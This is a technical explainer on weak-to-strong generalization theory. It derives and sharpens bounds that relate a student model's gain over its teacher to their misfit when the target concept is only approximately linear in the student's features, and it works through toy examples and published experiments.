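# Weak-to-strong guarantees when the concept is only approximately linear in the student's features

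## What does it mean for a concept to be linearly decodable, and what does that guarantee?

Weak-to-strong generalization is the tendency of a capable machine-learning model (the student) to become more accurate than the weaker model (the teacher) whose answers it was trained on. Researchers study it as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. A concept is linearly decodable from a model if some weighted sum of the model's internal activations gives the concept's value. Several mathematical guarantees that the student will outperform its teacher assume that such a sum gives the value exactly.

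Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI began this line of research with *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They trained a small language model, the teacher, on correct labels, then trained a much larger model, the student, on the teacher's predictions for fresh examples. They also trained the larger model separately on correct labels to measure its best performance, or ceiling. The "performance gap recovered" is the share of the gap between teacher and ceiling that the student closes. With a teacher at about the level of GPT-2, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks. When predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%. More recently, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used AI agents to search for better training methods. On a pair of small models, the agents' methods recovered 0.97 of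 the gap, compared with 0.23 for the best method that two of the researchers had tuned by hand, though one of the agents' top ideas gave no clear improvement at production scale. The basic theory concerns a simpler method, in which the student fits its teacher's labels as closely as it can.

### The terms, on a small example

For each input, the pretrained student computes a vector of internal activations, called its *features*. In the basic theory, the features stay fixed and training adjusts only a *linear head*, which computes a weighted sum of them. Suppose there are two independent features, x₁ and x₂, each equal to +1 or −1 with equal probability. A head then computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ for some weights w₁ and w₂, and the set of all such functions is the *student's span*, S.

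The *target* f is the true function that both models should compute. If f = 2x₁ + x₂, the weights 2 and 1 reproduce it exactly, and the target is *realizable*. Suppose instead that f = 2x₁ + x₂ + ½x₁x₂. The product x₁x₂ is +1 when the features agree and −1 when they differ, and it is uncorrelated with either feature, so no weighted sum of x₁ and x₂ can approximate even part of it. The best head therefore still has weights 2 and 1, and the leftover ½x₁x₂ is the *residual*, r. Its size ε is the mean of its square, which is ¼ here. A positive ε is called *misspecification*.

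The operator P replaces a function with the nearest member of the span, and Q gives the remainder, so r = Qf. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) calls the size of the residual the "clean-label risk floor". Clean labels come from the target itself, not from the teacher, and even with an unlimited number of them, a linear head's error cannot fall below ε.

The teacher is another function, g, with error e = g − f. The student never sees f. It settles on the head whose outputs are closest to g in mean square; call the resulting function s. Writing ‖h‖² for the mean of h² over all inputs, the quantities that matter are these:

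- the teacher's error, ‖g − f‖², and the student's error, ‖s − f‖²;
- the *gain* G, which is the teacher's error minus the student's error;
- the *misfit* M = ‖s − g‖², which measures how far the trained student still disagrees with its teacher.

Anyone with unlabelled inputs can estimate the misfit, because it only compares the outputs of two models. The gain depends on the target, which is unknown in the intended application. A theorem relating the gain to the misfit is therefore useful.

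### The theorem and its proof

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved such a theorem for squared error. Let C be the set of functions that the student can compute by choosing a head. Suppose that C is convex, meaning that it contains the whole straight segment between any two of its members, and that the target f belongs to C. Then

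‖s − f‖² ≤ ‖g − f‖² − ‖s − g‖²,

or, in the shorter notation, G ≥ M. The student improves on its teacher by at least the amount by which it fails to imitate the teacher. The theorem places no condition on the teacher at all. Convexity is easy to satisfy: a blend of two weighted sums is another weighted sum, so the span of all linear heads is convex, and so is the smaller set that results from a cap on the length of the weight vector.

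The proof treats training as projection, so the student's function s is the point of C nearest to g. The proof then compares s with points slightly closer to the target. Below, ⟨a, b⟩ means the average of ab over inputs.

1. Start at s and go a fraction t of the way towards f, arriving at h = s + t(f − s). Both s and f belong to C, so by convexity h does too.
2. Since s is the nearest point of C to g, h cannot be nearer. Hence ‖h − g‖² ≥ ‖s − g‖². The left side expands to ‖s − g‖² + 2t⟨f − s, s − g⟩ + t²‖f − s‖².
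3. Cancel ‖s − g‖² on both sides, divide by t, and let t shrink to zero. What remains is ⟨f − s, s − g⟩ ≥ 0.
4. Now split the teacher's error at s. Because f − g = (f − s) + (s − g), it follows that ‖f − g‖² = ‖f − s‖² + ‖s − g‖² + 2⟨f − s, s − g⟩. Step 3 shows that the last term is not negative. Dropping it leaves a teacher's error at least as large as the student's error plus the misfit, which is the claim.

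The target, student and teacher form a triangle with an angle of at least 90 degrees at the student, so the side from teacher to target is the longest.

The argument uses realizability only in step 1. If f were outside C, the path from s towards f could leave C immediately, and a point on that path might well be closer to g than s is. The argument would still hold for the best approximation to f in C, and a second theorem by Charikar et al. accounts for the difference between f and that approximation with a correction term.

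For the full span of linear heads, the gain equals the misfit. From s one can move both towards f and away from it without leaving the span, so step 3 holds with both signs and the angle is exactly 90 degrees. Li and Cai write this as G = ‖Qe‖². The student removes the part of the teacher's error that lies outside its span and keeps the rest. With a cap on the weights, the gain can exceed the misfit. For example, take a single feature x₁, weights between −1 and 1, a target that is always zero and a teacher equal to 2x₁. The closest the student can get to the teacher is x₁. The teacher's error is 4, the student's is 1 and the misfit is 1, so the gain is 3.

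In the two-feature example, let the target be the realizable f = 2x₁ + x₂ and the teacher be g = x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂. The teacher underweights x₁ and adds a product term that is not in f. The linear head nearest to the teacher is s = x₁ + x₂.

| x₁, x₂ | Target | Teacher | Student | Teacher minus target | Student minus target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1, +1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| +1, −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
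| −1, +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| −1, −1 | −3 | −1 | −2 | 2 | 1 |

The teacher's mean squared error is 2 and the student's is 1. Student and teacher differ by 1 on every input, so the misfit is 1, equal to the gain. The theorem is only about average error, so the student can still be worse than its teacher on particular inputs, as it is on two of the four here.

### When the misfit is zero

Suppose the teacher had made only the mistake about x₁, so that g = x₁ + x₂. This function is in the student's span, so the student fits it exactly and the misfit is zero. The inequality then guarantees only that the student is no worse than its teacher. The gain is also zero, because two functions with zero mean squared difference agree on essentially every input. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025), which extends the theorem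 to other loss functions, notes that this happens whenever the teacher's function belongs to the student's function class.

Burns and colleagues made the matching observation about real models. A student that always agreed with its teacher would have recovered none of the gap. Their students did not always agree, but in many cases their rate of agreement with the teacher was noticeably higher than the teacher's accuracy, so they had learned some of its mistakes.

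Giving the student richer features shrinks the residual and can make the target realizable, but it can also shrink the misfit. Adding x₁x₂ as a third feature makes the target with the half product realizable. However, the teacher with the stray product also falls inside the new span, so the student now reproduces it, including the stray product.

### Label noise and small samples

A student can also err for reasons unrelated to the span of its features. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025) separates the sources of error. A clean label is the target's value plus random noise of variance σ². The teacher learns from n such labels, and the student learns from N inputs labelled by the teacher. The paper separately defines an approximation error, the smallest mean squared error that any head on the student's features achieves over the entire population of inputs. This error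 is the same quantity as ε, and its definition does not involve σ², n or N.

Noise and residual can produce the same mean squared error. Suppose a coin flip adds +½ or −½ to every label from the realizable target 2x₁ + x₂. The best head then has a mean squared error of ¼, the same as on noise-free labels from the target with the half product. One can distinguish the two cases by labeling the same input many times. Over a hundred labels of (+1, +1), the coin flips average out to about zero, while the half product adds +½ every time. However, inputs such as paragraphs of text seldom repeat.

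Too little data can also make the guarantee fail, for a different reason. Suppose the student is trained on only the first two rows of the table, where the teacher's labels are 3 and −1. With two weights it can match both labels exactly, and it learns x₁ + 2x₂. Over all four inputs, its misfit is 2 and its error is 2, the same as the teacher's error, whereas the theorem would have required an error of 2 − 2 = 0. The target is still realizable, but the theorem assumes that s is the nearest function to g over the whole population, and here it is nearest only on the sample. More inputs labelled by the same teacher would fix this, but would not reduce a residual.

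### Why exact realizability is implausible

One reason to doubt that a real concept is ever exactly linearly decodable is that a model may hold more concepts than it has activations. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) suppose that a model holds m concepts in d activations by adding up one direction per concept, each multiplied by the concept's value. A linear head that reads concept i then picks up that concept plus some multiple of every other concept whose direction overlaps with the head. Reading concept i exactly requires all of those other overlaps to be zero. If m is larger than d and each concept can appear on its own, the concepts cannot all be read exactly, because the m-by-m matrix of overlaps between heads and directions has rank at most d, while exact reading requires it to be the identity matrix, which has rank m.

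Garg and his co-authors therefore define linear decodability with a tolerance. The head must come within a fixed distance τ of the concept's value on every input in a given set, which keeps ε on those inputs below τ². Under this definition, if at most k concepts are active at a time, a model can store m concepts in a number of activations proportional to k² log m, so m can be far larger than d. Some concepts may still be free of interference, so the argument makes exact decoding unlikely for a given concept but doesn't rule it out.

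Researchers test whether a concept is readable by fitting a linear head, called a *probe*, to labelled examples, and the results are mixed. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists sentiment, grammatical gender and the latitude of places among the concepts with a linear form in some language models. Days of the week lie on a circle instead, and the numbers in an addition problem lie on a spiral. The survey's main point is that a claim of linearity is meaningful only for a particular model, layer, dataset and definition of the concept.

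How accurately a linear probe decodes a concept can depend strongly on how the concept is defined. In a model trained on records of the board game Othello, linear probes distinguished black stones from white ones with only 62–75% accuracy, but distinguished "my stone" from "your stone" with 99% accuracy. With each variable coded as ±1, a stone's colour is its ownership times the colour of the player to move, which is the same kind of product term as in the toy example.

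Syntax is another case, since reading it from activations takes a quadratic formula, according to *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026). *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong claim that every concept is a clean linear direction "almost certainly false". But a guarantee for one task only needs that task's concept to be linear.

The weak-to-strong experiments provide more direct evidence. Mulgund and Pabbaraju trained their strong models on correct labels, found that a non-trivial test loss remained, and concluded that realizability did not hold. Limited training data could account for some of that loss, so the loss does not measure the residual.

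Charikar and colleagues also tested a pretrained chemistry model as the student, with solubility as the target. For four of their eight teachers, the teacher's error minus the misfit was negative. Under the theorem, the student's mean squared error would then have to be below zero, which is impossible. In the most extreme case, the difference was −0.89 and the student's error was 1.39. At least one of the theorem's assumptions, exact realizability or unlimited data, had failed. They attribute the negative values to error terms too large to neglect.

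So the theorem's central assumption is probably false for most tasks people would want to apply it to, though it may be nearly true for some of them. Whether that is close enough depends on how quickly the guarantee weakens as ε increases from zero.

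## How much of the guaranteed gain is lost when the concept is only nearly linear?

Charikar and colleagues address this in their Theorem 2, which relaxes two assumptions of the realizable theorem at once. The target f may lie outside the set C of functions that the student can compute, and the student may see only n inputs labelled by the teacher, not the whole population. Let b be the member of C nearest to the target, so that ‖b − f‖² = ε, and let ŝ be the member of C that fits the teacher g best on the n inputs. Suppose that the outputs of the target, the teacher and every function in C stay within fixed limits. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

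‖ŝ − f‖² ≤ ‖g − f‖² − ‖ŝ − g‖² + O(√ε) + O((c/n)^¼) + O((log(1/δ)/n)^¼),

where c measures the complexity of C. The notation O(√ε) stands for a quantity no larger than some constant times √ε once ε is small. Without the last three terms, the inequality is the earlier G ≥ M: the gain is at least the misfit.

The square root matters because √ε is much larger than ε when ε is small. If the target has variance 1 and the best head explains 99% of it, then ε is 0.01 but √ε is 0.1. Depending on its constant, a term of that order could easily exceed the whole gain, or it could be harmless. The constant appears in the proof but not in the theorem's statement.

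When C is the full span of linear heads, b is Pf and ε is the size of the residual r, as before. When the weights are capped, ε also includes the error caused by the cap. For example, with one feature x₁ and weights between −1 and 1, the best head for the target 3x₁ is x₁, so ε is 4 even though the target is exactly linear in the feature.

### The constant hidden in the theorem

Leaving sampling aside for now, let s be the member of C nearest to the teacher over the whole population. The proof applies the realizable theorem to b, which does belong to C, and then accounts for the difference between b and the real target.

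1. With b in the role of the target, the realizable theorem gives ‖g − b‖² ≥ ‖s − b‖² + M.
2. By the triangle inequality, the distance from s to f is at most the distance from s to b plus the distance from b to f, which is √ε. Squaring gives ‖s − f‖² ≤ ‖s − b‖² + ε + 2√(ε‖s − b‖²).
3. In the same way, going from g to b by way of f gives ‖g − b‖² ≤ ‖g − f‖² + ε + 2√(ε‖g − f‖²).
4. Chaining the three inequalities gives ‖s − f‖² ≤ ‖g − f‖² − M + 2ε + 2√(ε‖g − f‖²) + 2√(ε‖s − b‖²).

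So the guaranteed gain is the misfit minus a penalty of

2ε + 2√(ε × teacher's error) + 2√(ε × distance between the student and the best head),

where the distance is again a mean square. Because all outputs stay within fixed limits, the teacher's error and the distance cannot exceed some constant, and the whole penalty shrinks like √ε.

A numerical example shows how large this penalty is. Let the teacher's mean squared error be 0.10, with ‖Pe‖² = 0.06 inside the student's span and ‖Qe‖² = 0.04 outside it. Let the target's residual have mean square ε = 0.01 and be uncorrelated with the teacher's error. An unrestricted linear head trained on this teacher keeps the error inside the span and cannot fit the residual, so the student's error is 0.06 + 0.01 = 0.07 and the true gain is 0.10 − 0.07 = 0.03. The misfit is the mean square of the part of the teacher's labels that lies outside the span.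 That part contains the teacher's outside error and the target's residual, so the misfit is 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05.

The student differs from the best head by Pe, so the distance in the last term is 0.06. The penalty is then 0.02 + 2√0.001 + 2√0.0006, or about 0.020 + 0.063 + 0.049 = 0.132, which is more than the teacher's error. The theorem holds but isn't useful for this student and teacher, because it allows the student an error of up to 0.182, nearly twice the teacher's, when the student's actual error is 0.07.

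Most of the penalty comes from the two triangle inequalities, which both assume the least favourable alignment. For a full span of linear heads, the alignment assumed in step 2 cannot occur, because the difference between s and b lies inside the span and the residual is perpendicular to the span, which makes the cross term zero. In step 3 the cross term depends on the correlation between the teacher's error and the residual, which is also zero in this example. The remaining penalty is 2ε = 0.02, the difference between the misfit of 0.05 and the gain of 0.03.

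### What the finite sample costs

The exponent ¼ in the sampling terms has a similar origin. By standard arguments, the population misfit of ŝ exceeds the smallest possible misfit M by at most order n^(−½). Since s is the nearest point of C to the teacher, this excess is at least ‖ŝ − s‖², so ‖ŝ − s‖² is also at most of order n^(−½). The proof then uses the triangle inequality to go from ŝ to the target through s, and the cross term contains ‖ŝ − s‖, which is at most of order n^(−¼).

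Such a term shrinks slowly, since halving it takes sixteen times as many inputs. If the constant in front were 1, the term would be 0.1 with ten thousand teacher-labelled inputs and 0.01 with a hundred million.

The rate is probably pessimistic for linear heads. Li and Cai analyse a head trained with a ridge penalty, which adds a cost for large weights. They compare the head fitted on N inputs with the one the same method would find given unlimited inputs. For a fixed penalty strength and under conditions on the features, the root-mean-square difference between the two is of order N^(−½), and so is the resulting change in the gain, so quadrupling the number of inputs halves this term. Li and Cai get the better rate by analysing least squares directly, whereas Charikar and colleagues use an argument that covers any convex set of bounded functions. The boundedness assumption also excludes linear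 heads with unlimited weights, so the sampling part of Theorem 2 strictly covers only capped heads.

### A sharper inequality

A more direct argument avoids both triangle inequalities. It works for every convex set of heads, and s is again the member of C nearest to the teacher.

1. Split the teacher's error at the student: g − f = (g − s) + (s − f). Squaring, averaging and subtracting the student's error gives G = M + 2⟨g − s, s − f⟩.
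2. Split the last factor at the best head: s − f = (s − b) + (b − f).
3. Because b belongs to C and s is the nearest point of C to g, ⟨g − s, s − b⟩ ≥ 0. This is step 3 of the realizable proof with b in place of f.
4. What remains is ⟨g − s, b − f⟩. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average product of two functions is never below minus the product of their root mean squares, which are √M and √ε here.

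Together these steps give

G ≥ M − 2√(εM).

Step 3 uses a standard fact about projections. Hazan's textbook *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) lists it as the Pythagorean theorem for convex sets, and Charikar and colleagues cite it for their own proof.

The new penalty depends on the misfit instead of the teacher's whole error, and it is never larger than the old one. The student is at least as close to the teacher as the best head is, so √M ≤ ‖g − b‖ ≤ ‖g − f‖ + √ε. Multiplying by 2√ε gives 2√(εM) ≤ 2√(ε‖g − f‖²) + 2ε, and the right-hand side is already part of the penalty in Theorem 2. In the numerical example, the new penalty is 2√0.0005, or about 0.045. Subtracting it from the misfit of 0.05 leaves a positive guaranteed gain of about 0.005, which is about a sixth of the true gain of 0.03.

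Writing the bound as M(1 − 2√(ε/M)) shows how much of the original guarantee survives:

| Residual ε as a fraction of the misfit | Share of the misfit still guaranteed as gain |
|---|---|
| 1/400 | 90% |
| 1/100 | 80% |
| 1/16 | 50% |
| 1/4 or more | none |

Whether a concept is close enough to linear for the guarantee to be useful depends on the teacher as well as on the student's features. A residual that barely reduces the guaranteed gain when the misfit is large can eliminate it when the misfit is small. Even a residual of one per cent of the misfit removes a fifth of the guaranteed gain.

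When only M and ε are known, a positive gain is guaranteed only if M exceeds 4ε, the threshold in the last row. This threshold cannot be lowered. In the earlier toy example, let the target be 2x₁ + x₂ + ½x₁x₂ and the teacher x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂. Then ε is ¼ and the misfit M is 1, which is exactly 4ε. The student and teacher both have an error of 1.25, so there is no gain.

The threshold also requires the teacher's error to exceed ε, because M must exceed 4ε and √M is at most √ε plus the square root of the teacher's error. No student can get below ε, so a student whose teacher is already at that level has nothing to gain. The condition therefore gets harder to satisfy as teachers improve, unless the student's features improve as well.

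The student's error can exceed its teacher's by at most ε, however bad the teacher is and however its mistakes are arranged. This follows from completing the square, since M − 2√(εM) = (√M − √ε)² − ε ≥ −ε. With ε = 0.01, a student trained on the teacher from the numerical example would have an error of at most 0.11, compared with a bound of 0.182 using Theorem 2's penalty.

### Capped and penalised weights

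The inequality also holds for capped weights, provided ε is measured against the capped heads. Suppose the target is 3x₁, as before, the weights must lie between −1 and 1, and the teacher is 2x₁. The student's closest fit to the teacher is x₁. Its error is 4, the teacher's is 1, and the misfit is 1. The gain is −3, which equals the bound, 1 − 2√4. Because every function here is linear in the feature, the whole loss comes from the cap.

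A ridge penalty needs more care because a student trained with one is generally not the function in the span nearest to the teacher. Li and Cai give an example in which the target is the constant 1 and training halves whatever constant the teacher supplies, so a teacher that outputs 2 produces a perfect student. A perfect teacher produces a student that outputs ½ and has an error of ¼. This student is worse than its teacher even though the target is in the span and the residual is therefore zero.

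The inequality still applies to such a student if one uses a smaller comparison set. A ridge solution is the closest function to the teacher among all heads whose weight vector has a norm no greater than its own. With these heads as the comparison set, the first case has ε = ¼ and M = ¼, so the bound is ¼ − ½ = −¼, which equals the actual gain. However, the set and ε now depend on the teacher's labels. A small residual in the full span therefore doesn't guarantee that a heavily penalised student will improve on the teacher.

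### The exact gain for linear heads

For an unrestricted linear head, one can replace the inequality with an equation. As in the realizable case, the term in step 3 is exactly zero. Moreover, g − s is Qg, the part of the teacher's labels outside the span, and b − f is −r. Hence

G = M − 2⟨r, Qg⟩.

The teacher's labels are the target plus the teacher's error, so Qg = r + Qe. Substituting this into M = ‖Qg‖² and collecting terms gives a second form:

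G = ‖Qe‖² − ε.

Li and Cai prove this identity in Proposition 4.1, which also covers students trained on a weighted mixture of several teachers. The student's error omits the part of the teacher's error that the student's features cannot express, but includes the student's own residual. The student therefore improves on its teacher exactly when the omitted part is larger than the residual. In the numerical example, the omitted part is 0.04 and the residual is 0.01.

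Both forms are exact, but they require different quantities. The first uses the misfit, which we can estimate, but also requires the correlation between the residual and the teacher's labels. The second uses only sizes, but one of them is the size of part of the teacher's error, which we can't compute without the target.

If that correlation is unknown, the gain can only be bounded within an interval. A theorem of Li and Cai on sensitivity to unknown targets implies that, given the misfit M and an upper limit ε on the size of the residual, the gain can be anything from M − 2√(εM) to M + 2√(εM). Each end is the gain for some target compatible with the same teacher and student. For linear heads, their theorem therefore already contains the sharper inequality and the 4ε threshold, and shows that neither can be improved without further information. In the example, the interval runs from about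 0.005 to about 0.095.

The teacher's error does not determine the gain either. Li and Cai show that, for a given teacher's error, the gain can lie anywhere between −ε and that error minus ε, provided that at least one direction lies inside the span and at least one outside it. In the example, this range is −0.01 to 0.09. The gain is lowest when the teacher's error lies entirely inside the span, because the student then copies all of it and adds its own residual.

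### Why the penalty scales as √ε but the loss only as ε

It may look contradictory that the gain can fall short of the misfit by an amount of order √ε when the student can never lose more than ε. Since Qe = Qg − r, the exact formula can also take the form

G = ‖Qg − r‖² − ε.

The first term is a square and cannot be negative, so the gain is at least −ε. But expanding the square produces the cross term −2⟨r, Qg⟩. The two functions in this inner product have root mean squares √ε and √M, so for a fixed misfit the cross term can be as large as 2√(εM), which is much larger than ε when ε is small.

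Both statements hold because a large cross term requires a large misfit. With M = 1 and ε = 0.0001, the gain can fall short of the misfit by 0.02, which is two hundred times ε, but it is still at least 0.98. The cross term can make the gain negative only if M is below 4ε, and then its bound, 2√(εM), is also below 4ε.

The difference of order √ε is the error from using the misfit to measure the gain, and it can arise without any change in the student's performance. To see this, we can add a third independent ±1 feature, x₃, to the toy example and let the target's residual be 0.1x₁x₂. We compare three teachers whose errors are identical inside the span, with mean square 0.06, and equally large outside it, with mean square 0.04.

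| Teacher's error outside the span | Part of the teacher's labels outside the span | Misfit | Gain | Range allowed by M and ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2x₁x₂ | 0.3x₁x₂ | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.03 to 0.15 |
| 0.2x₁x₃ | 0.1x₁x₂ + 0.2x₁x₃ | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.005 to 0.095 |
| −0.2x₁x₂ | −0.1x₁x₂ | 0.01 | 0.03 | −0.01 to 0.03 |

All three teachers produce the same student, with an error of 0.07, because a linear head ignores every product term. The gain is 0.03 each time, while the misfit varies ninefold. The first teacher exaggerates a product that is in the target. The student drops the whole product, so the misfit includes the genuine part as well as the exaggeration. The third teacher gives the product the wrong sign, so the target and the error partly cancel in its labels. The student therefore appears to agree with it closely, and the gain is three times the misfit. A misfit below 4ε is too small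 to guarantee a gain, but the student may still have improved.

The middle row is the original example. When the residual and the teacher's error are uncorrelated, the cross term is exactly 2ε and the square root disappears. Under that assumption, with the same teacher's error, varying only the residual gives the following figures.

| ε | Misfit | True gain | Lower bound from Theorem 2 | Lower bound from the sharper inequality |
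|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0401 | 0.0399 | 0.029 | 0.036 |
| 0.001 | 0.041 | 0.039 | 0.004 | 0.028 |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.082 | 0.005 |
| 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.02 | −0.139 | −0.009 |
| 0.04 | 0.08 | 0 | −0.224 | −0.033 |

The misfit rises down the table while the gain falls. A student with poorer features disagrees more with its teacher, partly because it cannot express some things that the teacher gets right. The student in the last row has the largest misfit but did not improve at all, so a large misfit alone does not show a large gain.

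The true gain stays positive until ε reaches 0.04. The sharper inequality guarantees a gain when ε is below about 0.013, and Theorem 2 only when ε is below about 0.0012. This difference matters beyond squared error because *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) has the same O(√ε) term in its bound for a loss on predicted probabilities. A bound of that form can stop guaranteeing a gain at an ε more than thirty times smaller than the one that erases the gain.

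## When does a small residual erase the gain?

A residual of one per cent of the target's variance can turn a gain into a loss or leave it untouched, depending on the teacher. One small model is enough to show how. Let u₁, u₂ and u₃ be independent random signs, like x₁ and x₂ in the earlier examples. The student's features are u₁ and u₂, and the target is

f = u₁ + 0.1u₁u₂.

The best linear head is u₁, which explains 99% of the target's variance. The residual is r = 0.1u₁u₂, so ε is 0.01. With no limit on its weights, the head reproduces only the part of the teacher's labels that is linear in u₁ and u₂.

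| Teacher | Labels | Student | Teacher's error | Student's error | Misfit | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | u₁ + 0.1u₁u₂ + 0.1u₂ | u₁ + 0.1u₂ | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| Uninformed | u₁ + 0.1u₂ + 0.1u₃ | u₁ + 0.1u₂ | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Exaggerating | u₁ + 0.2u₁u₂ | u₁ | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0 |

The informed teacher has the product term exactly right. Its only mistake is the added 0.1u₂, which the student copies because it is linear in the student's features. The student also loses the product term, so its error is twice the teacher's. If the realizable theorem applied, it would guarantee a gain of at least the misfit, which is 0.01. But here the misfit comes entirely from the student dropping the correct product term.

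The uninformed teacher's labels omit the product but contain a stray 0.1u₃, which the student drops because it cannot express it. Since neither the teacher nor the student has the product, the student loses nothing by omitting it, and the gain equals the misfit.

The exaggerating teacher doubles the coefficient of the product, which gives it an error of 0.1u₁u₂. Its student's error is −0.1u₁u₂, which has the same mean square, so the gain is exactly zero. The misfit is 4ε, the threshold from the previous section.

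The informed and uninformed teachers produce the same student, with the same misfit and residual. That student is worse than the informed teacher but better than the uninformed one, only because the informed teacher is more accurate.

### The rule behind the three cases

For any teacher, split the part of its labels outside the student's span into a multiple of the residual and a remainder:

Qg = t·r + v,

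where v is uncorrelated with r. The number t is the slope from regressing the teacher's labels on the residual. It is 1 if the labels contain the residual at its true size, 0 if they contain none of it and 2 if they double it.

The exact gain for an unrestricted head is M − 2⟨r, Qg⟩, as derived earlier. Since v is uncorrelated with r, the inner product is tε, and therefore

G = M − 2tε.

The three gains in the table follow from t = 1, t = 0 and t = 2. The misfit itself is t²ε + ‖v‖², so another way to write the rule is

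G = ‖v‖² − t(2 − t)ε.

The student gains by dropping v, which is unrelated to the residual. But it also drops the teacher's version of the residual, which can offset that gain. When t is between 0 and 2, the teacher's version is closer to the truth than no version, so dropping it makes the student less accurate. Outside that range, dropping it helps or does no harm.

| t | Misfit if v = 0 | Gain if v = 0 |
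|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ½ | 0.25ε | −0.75ε |
| 1 | ε | −ε |
| 1½ | 2.25ε | −0.75ε |
| 2 | 4ε | 0 |
| 3 | 9ε | 3ε |

As the teacher learns the residual, moving from t = 0 to t = 1, the misfit rises and the gain falls. To compensate, v would need a mean square at least as large as the loss in the last column. Whether a small residual erases the gain therefore depends on how much of the residual the teacher has learned and how much unrelated error the student can remove. For a gain to remain, the unrelated error must exceed ε at t = 1, while any amount is enough at t = 0.

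If t and v are both zero, the student reproduces its teacher's labels, as in the earlier case of zero misfit. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) describes a failure of this kind for classifiers. The teacher is a set of coarse rules that label only some texts. A student that sees only which words occur in a text can match the rules perfectly on the texts they cover, so it corrects none of their mistakes there, and it performs trivially on the rest. The informed teacher's student has positive misfit, so its failure is harder to notice.

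### How bad the loss can be

The loss is largest, at ε, when t is 1 and v is zero, as with the informed teacher. Relative to the teacher's error, however, the loss is unbounded. If we replace the informed teacher's stray term with 0.01u₂, its error is 0.0001 and its student's error is 0.0101, which is 101 times as large. A perfect teacher has no error, but its student has an error of 0.01. An extra error of one per cent of the variance may be tolerable on a task where the teacher was already mediocre, but it would undo nearly all the work that went into a very accurate teacher.

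The average also doesn't show how the loss is distributed across inputs. In the example, the missing product shifts every output by 0.1. A residual with the same ε could instead be zero on 99% of inputs and 1 in size on the other 1%. Even if the teacher were correct on that 1%, its student would be off by 1 on each of those inputs.

A student can end up less accurate than its teacher even when the student's best head is clearly more accurate than the teacher. Suppose the informed teacher's stray term is 0.3u₂, so that its error is 0.09. The best head has an error of only 0.01, but the student trained on this teacher's labels has an error of 0.10, because it can filter out none of the teacher's error.

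Li and Cai give a similar example with a student whose residual has size 2 and pairs of teachers whose average error is 5. The average student's error is 3 if the larger error direction lies outside the student's span and 6 if it lies inside.

Besides the residual, the teacher's error also limits how good the student can become. According to Li and Cai, Medvedev and colleagues proved that the student's error is at least three quarters of the square of the teacher's error, under a condition on how the teacher and student shrink their outputs. A simple case shows where the square comes from. In this case, the target has mean square 1 and is exactly linear in the student's features, and multiplying all the teacher's labels by any one constant would not improve them.

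1. Because no constant would help, the labels are uncorrelated with their own error: ⟨g, e⟩ = 0. Since g = f + e, this gives ⟨f, e⟩ = −‖e‖².
2. The student keeps Pe, the part of the error inside its span. The target lies in the span, so ⟨f, Pe⟩ is also −‖e‖².
3. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the root mean square of Pe is at least ‖e‖². The student's error is therefore at least ‖e‖⁴, the square of the teacher's error.

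For accurate teachers, the residual is a more serious obstacle than this limit. If the teacher's error is 0.01, the limit is 0.0001, but a residual of one per cent already keeps the student's error at or above 0.01.

### An experiment with the roles reversed

Charikar and colleagues produced losses of this kind by swapping the teacher and the student. In their synthetic experiments, a random five-layer neural network turned eight input numbers into sixteen features, and each target was a random weighted sum of those features. To make imperfect versions of this network, they trained a two-layer and an eight-layer network on ten such targets, with 2,000 examples of each. In a second version of the experiment, they instead copied the true network twice and added random noise to the parameters, with a standard deviation of 0.05 for one copy and 0.01 for the other.

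For each of 100 new tasks, a linear head on the teacher's features was fitted using 2,000 correct labels, and one on the student's features was fitted using 2,000 fresh inputs labelled by the teacher. In the normal arrangement, the student had the eight-layer network or the less noisy copy, and its gain over the teacher was close to the misfit, the amount by which the two differed. With the roles swapped, the student was worse than its teacher by roughly the misfit.

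Their explanation is that the new teachers' labels were so close to the true ones that any disagreement with them was a mistake. The identity for the gain is consistent with this explanation. If the teacher's error is close to zero, then Qg is close to r, so t is close to 1 and v is close to zero. The misfit is then about ε and the gain about −ε.

The same identity covers both plots. Suppose someone tries to predict the residual by multiplying Qg, the part of the labels that the student dropped, by a constant. The best constant is p = tε/M, and the rule becomes

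G = (1 − 2p)M.

If what the student dropped carries no information about the residual, p is 0 and the gain equals the misfit. The gain is zero at p = ½, as with the exaggerating teacher, and at p = 1, where the student dropped the residual itself, the loss equals the misfit. A slope near −1 in a plot of gain against misfit therefore indicates that the students mostly discarded correct information.

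Since an unrestricted head can lose at most the residual ε, a loss as large as the misfit means that the students' features left a residual at least that large. Charikar and colleagues measured the two errors and the misfit but not the residual, so this inference assumes that gradient descent came close to the best-fitting head.

In another variant, they restored the original roles, with two layers for the teacher and eight for the student, but cut the data for learning both networks' features from 20,000 examples to 1,250, with 250 for each of five tasks. The amount of data for fitting the heads stayed the same. The resulting plot resembled those from the swapped experiments. They conclude that the simpler network had learned better features from the scarce data, and that "weak" and "strong" should depend on the quality of a model's features, not on its size.

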